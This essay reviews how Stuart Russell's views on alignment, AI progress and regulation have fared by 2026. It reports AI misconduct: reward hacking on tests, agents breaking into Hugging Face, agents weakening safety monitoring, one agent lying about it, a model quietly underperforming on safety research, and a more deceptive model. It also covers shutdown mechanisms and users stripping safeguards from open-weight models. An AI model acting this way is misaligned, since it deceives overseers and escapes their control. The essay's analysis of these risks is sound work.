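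Training of this kind often rewards results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The objective *R* is then to pass the tests, while the user cares about *U*, a program that works. A model can score well on *R* by writing code that recognises the tests and does nothing else useful. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is King Midas's problem on a small scale, and it remains unsolved. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who invented RLHF, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

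In October 2026, Russell was again describing the problem in his 2019 terms. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title means "It is impossible to fully align AI with human interests", describes his remarks in detail. He said the standard model worked well in the laboratory. A robot that can only move around a lab can safely take orders such as going to the lift or fetching a visitor, because people can foresee most of what might happen. Problems arise, he said, when a machine can do far more and works in the real world. He brought up King Midas again, but the report does not mention imitation.

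A month later, he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that chatbots trained to please their users may tell them what they want to hear, even when it is wrong, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). This is also a complaint about a specified reward, since the chatbots are trained for approval as a proxy for truth. The imitation argument is about what an LLM learns from human text, while the older argument is about what developers reward later in training. As developers have come to use more reinforcement learning, the older argument has become more relevant to LLMs than it was when ChatGPT came out.

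### Understanding a request and respecting its limits

LLMs have nevertheless made some of Russell's 2019 examples look dated. He told Perry about Bob Wilensky's Unix Consultant, which had to understand that a user who asks for more disk space doesn't want it to delete every file. It would do better to offer to empty the trash. He also mentioned the philosopher Paul Grice's point that people often don't mean literally what they say. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, not a question about physical ability. The companion who offers tea at the desert petrol station shows the same kind of understanding. Russell said that a standard-model machine "doesn't understand any of that".

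A chatbot in 2026 will normally get all three right. It learned the exceptions by imitating people, who rely on such unstated limits whenever they talk, rather than from a list written by engineers. Russell may still be right that nobody can write down everything people care about, but a machine can learn much of it without anyone writing it down. His examples no longer show that engineers must build a machine to be uncertain about its objective for it to pick up what people leave unsaid.

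The reply is that a machine can have an excellent estimate of *U* and still choose whatever scores highest on *R*, just as a fraudster can understand what the victim wants and still cheat them. The self-driving car in the 2019 example could know that the passenger's child was in hospital and still drive on to the airport.

Several incidents in 2026 support this reply. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. People don't need to be told not to hack another company while doing a task, any more than they need to be told not to empty a bank account to buy coffee. An agent capable of such a breach could probably have explained why it was wrong.

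In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The agents' behavior resembles fetching the coffee no matter what, and Russell's proposal looks most useful in cases like this, since a machine that was unsure what it was allowed to do would have had a reason to ask. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. That is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, but LLMs also give false accounts of themselves for no apparent purpose. In his Senate testimony, Russell described a case in which ChatGPT reported that it had failed to find an article in several databases, although it had no internet access at the time.

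The next month, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. The King Midas story fits this case poorly, because the model understood the request well enough to have doubts about it and held back rather than pursuing the task too single-mindedly. The case is closer to the imitation argument, in which a machine acts on goals of its own. But the problem grew during reinforcement learning, so imitation can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

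These failures came to public attention, so they are weak evidence of how often LLMs ignore limits they understand. For everyday requests to a chatbot, the objection to Russell's 2019 examples seems right. For agents that work for a long time with access to real computer systems, his worry has held up better than his explanation. He expected machines to overstep because they didn't know what people cared about, but some overstep when they very likely do know.

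### Did Russell change his mind about "alignment"?

OpenAI called off the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to *OpenAI отозвала модель Astra 6.1*, a Russian-language summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the model was substantially more deceptive than earlier versions and ignored standard safety protocols. OpenAI could still hold the model back and try again. Russell said in 2019 that people can do this until machines become more intelligent than they are.

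In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA's report of the interview, he said he first used the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want. He considers such a machine unattainable.

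The headline is milder than what Russell said in 2019, though it sounds like a change of mind. He told Perry that the phrase "value alignment" might have caused a misunderstanding, because the goal was "not to build machines whose values are identical to those of humans". He also called building in the right objective "fundamentally impossible". Three months later, Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reported the same view, that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function. Russell was a little gentler in an essay for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, where he wrote that the "difficulty" of specifying objectives would make the standard model "progressively untenable".

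His regret about having used the word "alignment" may be new, but his reasons for it were also public well before 2026. In the April 2023 talk, he said the word suggests that people will align the machine once "and then off they go", and that this would never happen in practice. He argued that machines would always be uncertain about human preferences, because people have never had to choose in many of the situations that machines might bring about. InternetUA reports the same complaint about a one-off process three and a half years later. In 2024, he also objected to "making AI safe", because it suggests that AI arrives from somewhere else, like an alien spaceship, and that people then have to make it harmless. He wanted researchers to talk about making safe AI instead.

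Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Patel describes Christiano's aim as a superintelligence that "does what we ask the way we mean it", which doesn't require the machine to know everything people want. This aim is much closer to Russell's helper at the petrol station than to the perfect match he rejects, so his remarks don't show that this kind of alignment is impossible.

In Russell's own theory, a machine that never finishes learning people's preferences should always have some reason to defer, so the impossibility of perfect alignment is no reason for despair. But the machine has to recognise how much it doesn't know. Russell acknowledged this in 2023, when he said that the robot stops leaving the choice to people once it "believes it has perfect knowledge of human preferences". In the ERR interview in November 2026, he was still proposing machines that remain uncertain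 about their goals. He added that when they lack information, they should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's.

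## How have his views on the pace of AI and on regulation changed?

Russell gave no date for AGI in the 2019 interview, but in *Human Compatible* he put his own timeline at about eighty years, which he called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. He added that a single conceptual breakthrough could bring superhuman AI much sooner. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, he rejected the idea that work on a distant danger can wait. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years, he argued, nobody would say it was too soon to start work on a defence.

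### The pace of AI

In May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, CNN reported that Russell thought LLMs could bring general-purpose AI one step closer. By July 2024 he was less impressed. He said that many basic concepts were missing, that LLMs "may be a detour on the route to AGI", and that scaling them up was "not the answer". He disagreed with Peter Norvig, his textbook co-author, who believed that researchers had already found the basic template for AGI, as the Wright brothers had for the aeroplane.

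The claim that LLMs "may be a detour" has no deadline, so it hasn't strictly been disproved. But it looks considerably less likely than it did in 2024, because the most capable systems of late 2026 were all developed from LLMs.

In December 2025, Russell told Damian Whitworth that "we may have reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up all the high-quality text (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He also called the evidence that AI was useful "pretty mixed", even for routine programming.

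Within a year, Russell's remark about a plateau had proved wrong. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and doubled every few months, reaching many hours by late 2026. Most of the tasks involve software, the field in which Russell had expressed doubts, though a model that completes test tasks may not make a company more productive.

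In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Russell may well have been right that good text was running out, but he wrongly assumed that progress depended on having more of it. Models can also learn from solutions that a computer can check, which doesn't require people to write more text.

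It is less clear whether reasoning models, which developers train in this way, count as the new ideas he thought were missing. In February 2020 he told Carnegie Council (2020) that an intelligent system needs knowledge and reasoning as well as large-scale learning from data, and that researchers were just beginning to combine them. Reasoning models seem to fit that description. But in a January 2026 interview, Russell described them as language models combined with classical algorithms that work systematically through many possible steps of thought. He said this combination was closer to AGI than a language model alone, but probably still not enough.

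His description fits a program like AlphaZero better than it fits most reasoning models. Developers mostly produced the reasoning by training the language model further, without attaching a separate reasoning program. So Russell was right that more text would not be enough, but LLMs relied less on older kinds of AI than he expected. When the interviewer asked what the remaining ideas might be, he declined to say, so no one else can check whether researchers have found them.

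Russell's gut feeling was that there was a 25% chance of the breakthroughs coming before the AI investment bubble burst, and a 75% chance of the bubble bursting first, because companies could not earn enough from AI at its existing level to justify their spending. He had told Whitworth that he hoped a crash would give the world "a decade of respite" in which to redirect the technology.

By early December 2026, the bubble had not clearly burst and the breakthroughs had not clearly come. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic was still able to offer its shares to the public on 19 November. Share prices fell sharply around then, but during a crisis over who would run the chipmaker Nvidia, not the shortage of revenue that Russell had in mind. His forecast has no deadline, and an outcome with a 25% chance can still happen, so even AGI arriving tomorrow wouldn't prove him wrong. His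 reasoning for the number has held up less well, because he assumed that AI would stay about as capable as it was.

Russell has also made more alarmed remarks. In the same interview as his plateau remark, he said the threat from AI now felt "quite a lot closer", though four years earlier he had told Whitworth that he felt no "visceral fear" of it. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* attributes to him the view that AI has crossed a threshold beyond which a system is capable enough to achieve its objectives regardless of what people want. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported a similar warning about AI agents.

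These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology has stalled, though he doesn't withdraw what he said about a plateau or give a new date for AGI. They fit better with his view that AGI still needs new ideas, because an agent can escape people's control by being very good at, say, breaking into computers, without matching people at everything else.

### Slowing down and stopping

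In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Russell brought up two fictional societies that ban intelligent machines, Samuel Butler's and the one in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. He said a ban "doesn't feel like a possible direction" because the potential benefits of AI were so enormous, but he allowed that bigger catastrophes might change people's minds.

In March 2023, Russell signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which produced the podcast, asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2025, he signed the institute's statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

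All of this is consistent with what he told Perry, since he could predict that people wouldn't stop and still ask them to. His prediction has held up so far. No major lab observed the six-month pause, and by 2026 companies were training systems far more powerful than GPT-4.

Russell said in January 2026 that the second statement was not meant to demand a ban. By his account, it said only that AGI must wait until it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. But the statement itself used the word "prohibition", and a conditional prohibition is still a prohibition until someone meets the condition, which nobody could do in 2026. His reference to AGI also made the demand sound stricter than it was, since the statement concerned superintelligence, which would presumably come later.

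In October 2026, Russell criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. According to InternetUA, he wanted mandatory state certification of models before release instead. Certification would keep models off the market until somebody had shown that they were safe, whereas a slowdown would only delay their arrival. Russell had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but since 2025 he has asked for release to be conditional on safety.

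He has also changed how he talks about the benefits of AI, which were his reason for thinking a halt implausible. In 2024, he still stressed them, saying that AGI would be worth at least 15 quadrillion dollars and that each step towards it would make stopping harder, like moving closer to a magnet. In January 2026, however, he said that many of the promised benefits don't require AGI. His example was protein folding, where work on specialised models had won a Nobel Prize, and he recommended narrow models with built-in knowledge from fields such as biology and physics.

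In 2019, Russell saw no "safety to be found in focusing on tool AI". He has not withdrawn his argument that narrow projects can lead to general agents. But if narrow tools can provide better medicine, people give up less by going without AGI, and a halt becomes easier to imagine.

In his 2024 talk, Russell described a more unusual alternative, the "formal oracle", an AI system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. It can be extremely useful, but it cannot lie to people because it can only derive true consequences from what they give it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows the appeal of this idea, because a computer checked the result and mathematicians did not have to trust Claude. Claude is not a formal oracle, since it can do much more than choose proof steps.

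### The race, in court

Russell says competition keeps companies from slowing down by themselves. He told Whitworth that the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, saw an arms race that only governments could stop and expected them to act only after "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". This might be a financial crash, a collapse of communications or a small engineered pandemic. Russell had made much the same remark about bigger catastrophes in 2019, but now someone running one of the companies was apparently saying it.

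Russell repeated his argument about competition in court in May 2026, when he testified for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, claimed that its leaders had broken a promise to keep it a non-profit. Russell was the only expert Musk's side called to testify directly about AI technology. He told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, SecurityWeek reported. The dangers he listed also included discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

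The judge had ruled beforehand that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" in his testimony, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), so the jury was not to hear the main reason for his concern. As eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out, evidence that competition is dangerous also doesn't show that OpenAI broke a particular commitment.

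Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour. The fee is no reason to think he changed his views, since he had expressed them for years without being paid by Musk. But Musk owns a competing AI company, and Russell had said "He's in the race" about him five months earlier.

### What should the rules say?

Russell told Perry that governments should start with common-sense rules. Besides a ban on AI systems that impersonate people, he suggested that a company should not be able to fire someone, or a court to jail them, on the decision of an algorithm alone. He also thought that anyone who wants to put an AI system on the internet should have to pass safety checks, as app developers do before they can sell through an app store. But he said of these checks, "I don't know yet what that regulation should say."

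By 2024 he was proposing behavioural red lines, a short list of obviously unacceptable acts that a regulator can define clearly. He argued that "safe" is too vague a word to put in a law, because what counts as safe depends on context and culture. In January 2026, he contrasted AI with aircraft, for which the basic requirement is easy to state: the plane should not touch the ground unless you want it to. His examples of red lines in 2024 were an AI system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. In 2026 he also listed posing as a human. A ban on that was the one rule he had been sure of in 2019.

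The developer would have to prove in advance that its system will not cross these lines. As a backup, Russell suggested a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch to use when a system crosses one of the lines.

He wants proof because the risk he would accept is so small. If people tolerate a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he told Whitworth, then the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. By his reckoning, this makes AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". His own threshold implies a far larger factor if one believes the heads of Google and Anthropic, who have put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 10% and 25%. Even 10% is ten million times one in 100 million. All these figures are guesses, but the threshold explains why ordinary testing cannot satisfy him. If a system fails with probability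 *p* each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 million trials, testers would need to run about 300 million trials without a failure. A system that failed at exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

A law would not stop people who ignore it, so Russell also wants computers to block unproven software. He proposes "proof-carrying code", a technique from the 1990s. The developer supplies a program with a mathematical proof that it obeys a certain rule. The computer's hardware checks each step of the proof, which is much easier than finding the proof, and runs the program only if every step is valid. Nobody has to trust the developer or an authority that issues certificates. Russell added that approved software might refuse to run on computers without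 such a checker, to give people a reason to replace those computers quickly.

### Can anyone supply the proof?

The main objection is that nobody can prove such things about an LLM. Early proof-carrying code dealt with rules such as "this program never uses memory that belongs to another program", which engineers can state in terms of the program's instructions. "Never advise a terrorist on biological weapons" concerns what a text means and who is reading it. An LLM's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and no one knows how to derive a proof about meaning from them.

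Some red lines are easier, because engineers can enforce them outside the model. An LLM on a computer with no network connection can't break into other computers, and proving this would mean proving something about the computer rather than the LLM. But much of the value of agents comes from giving them access to other systems.

AI companies say they cannot comply with a law that requires high confidence in their systems' safety, and that China will win if governments insist on it. Russell replied in 2024 that "this is not the human race's problem," and that the companies had chosen a technology nobody can confidently call safe. He compared them to an aviation industry that gives up on machines and breeds enormous birds to carry passengers. When the regulator points out that the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, the breeders lobby to abolish the rules. On China, he told Whitworth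 that developers there already have to submit their systems to rigorous government testing.

The bird analogy is a good answer to who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't make the proof easier to find. Until somebody finds it, a law of this kind would keep every LLM off the market, including those people already use every day, and governments would have to accept that openly.

Russell's own comparisons suggest a less drastic law. He said society demands proof in advance for medicines and aeroplanes, but regulators approve medicines after clinical trials, often without anyone fully understanding how the drug works, and certify aircraft through both analysis and testing. In 2024, he hoped for AI so well constructed that "we don't have to do any testing". InternetUA reports that by October 2026 he was comparing models to passenger planes, which may not fly without lengthy trials and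 a safety certificate. If he would accept trials for AI as well, governments could start requiring them now. OpenAI's own tests were good enough to make it cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and under certification the company would no longer make that decision itself. Passing such trials would not come close to showing that the risk is as low as one in 100 million.

### Misuse

Russell said in 2019 that even if researchers solved the control problem, somebody could use the same technology to build a system without "a safety catch". He compared this to malware, only much worse. He called for international policing but admitted he had no good solution.

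In November 2026 he warned that nearly the same thing could happen within a year. He told ERR that open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and alter, could become a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users can strip out the safeguards and get help with making biological weapons. Daily Baltic reports that his possible remedy is a security lock that manufacturers build into chips and nobody can remove.

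This forecast can be checked in November 2027, though people may disagree about whether it has come true because of the words "could" and "comparable". It is plausible, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. But if he is right about the date, the lock will come too late, because it would not affect the chips that people already own. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards can also remove any instruction not to run on older chips.

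Russell also told ERR that AI agents need a universal shutdown mechanism, though he admitted it would be difficult to build. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. In the off-switch game, the machine lets people switch it off because it is unsure what they want. The shutdown code is for machines that are built differently and may resist.

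### Enfeeblement and autonomy

Russell's other long-term worry in 2019 was that people would forget how to run their own civilisation. He estimated that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each spent ten years learning, it has taken a trillion person-years of teaching and learning to keep civilisation going. Once machines can store and use all that knowledge, there is much less reason to spend fifteen years or more becoming a doctor. He thought the loss would be almost irreversible.

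In November 2026, he brought the worry much closer to the present. He told ERR that children who leave hard thinking to AI can quickly lose the ability to think for themselves, and that a good AI tutor should motivate them instead of just giving answers. Researchers can test this claim in schools, unlike a forecast about the whole of civilisation. It is also a narrower claim, since a child who does badly at essays because of a chatbot can still learn to write them later.

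His account of how people might lose their autonomy has changed more. In 2019, Perry suggested that machines that knew what people wanted should eventually take over government. Russell replied that people also want to make their own decisions. He thought a well-designed machine would take this into account and sometimes refuse to help, as parents do when they tell a child to tie their own shoelaces. He worried that people would be too lazy or short-sighted to listen.

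In January 2026, Russell warned that AI could replace one chief executive after another. If an AI system can run a company better than its chief executive, shareholders will demand the switch because a competitor has already made it. This pressure comes from other companies, not from laziness, so machines that respect human autonomy wouldn't prevent it. Russell said that governments could reserve certain jobs for people by law, and he joked that politicians would protect their own first.
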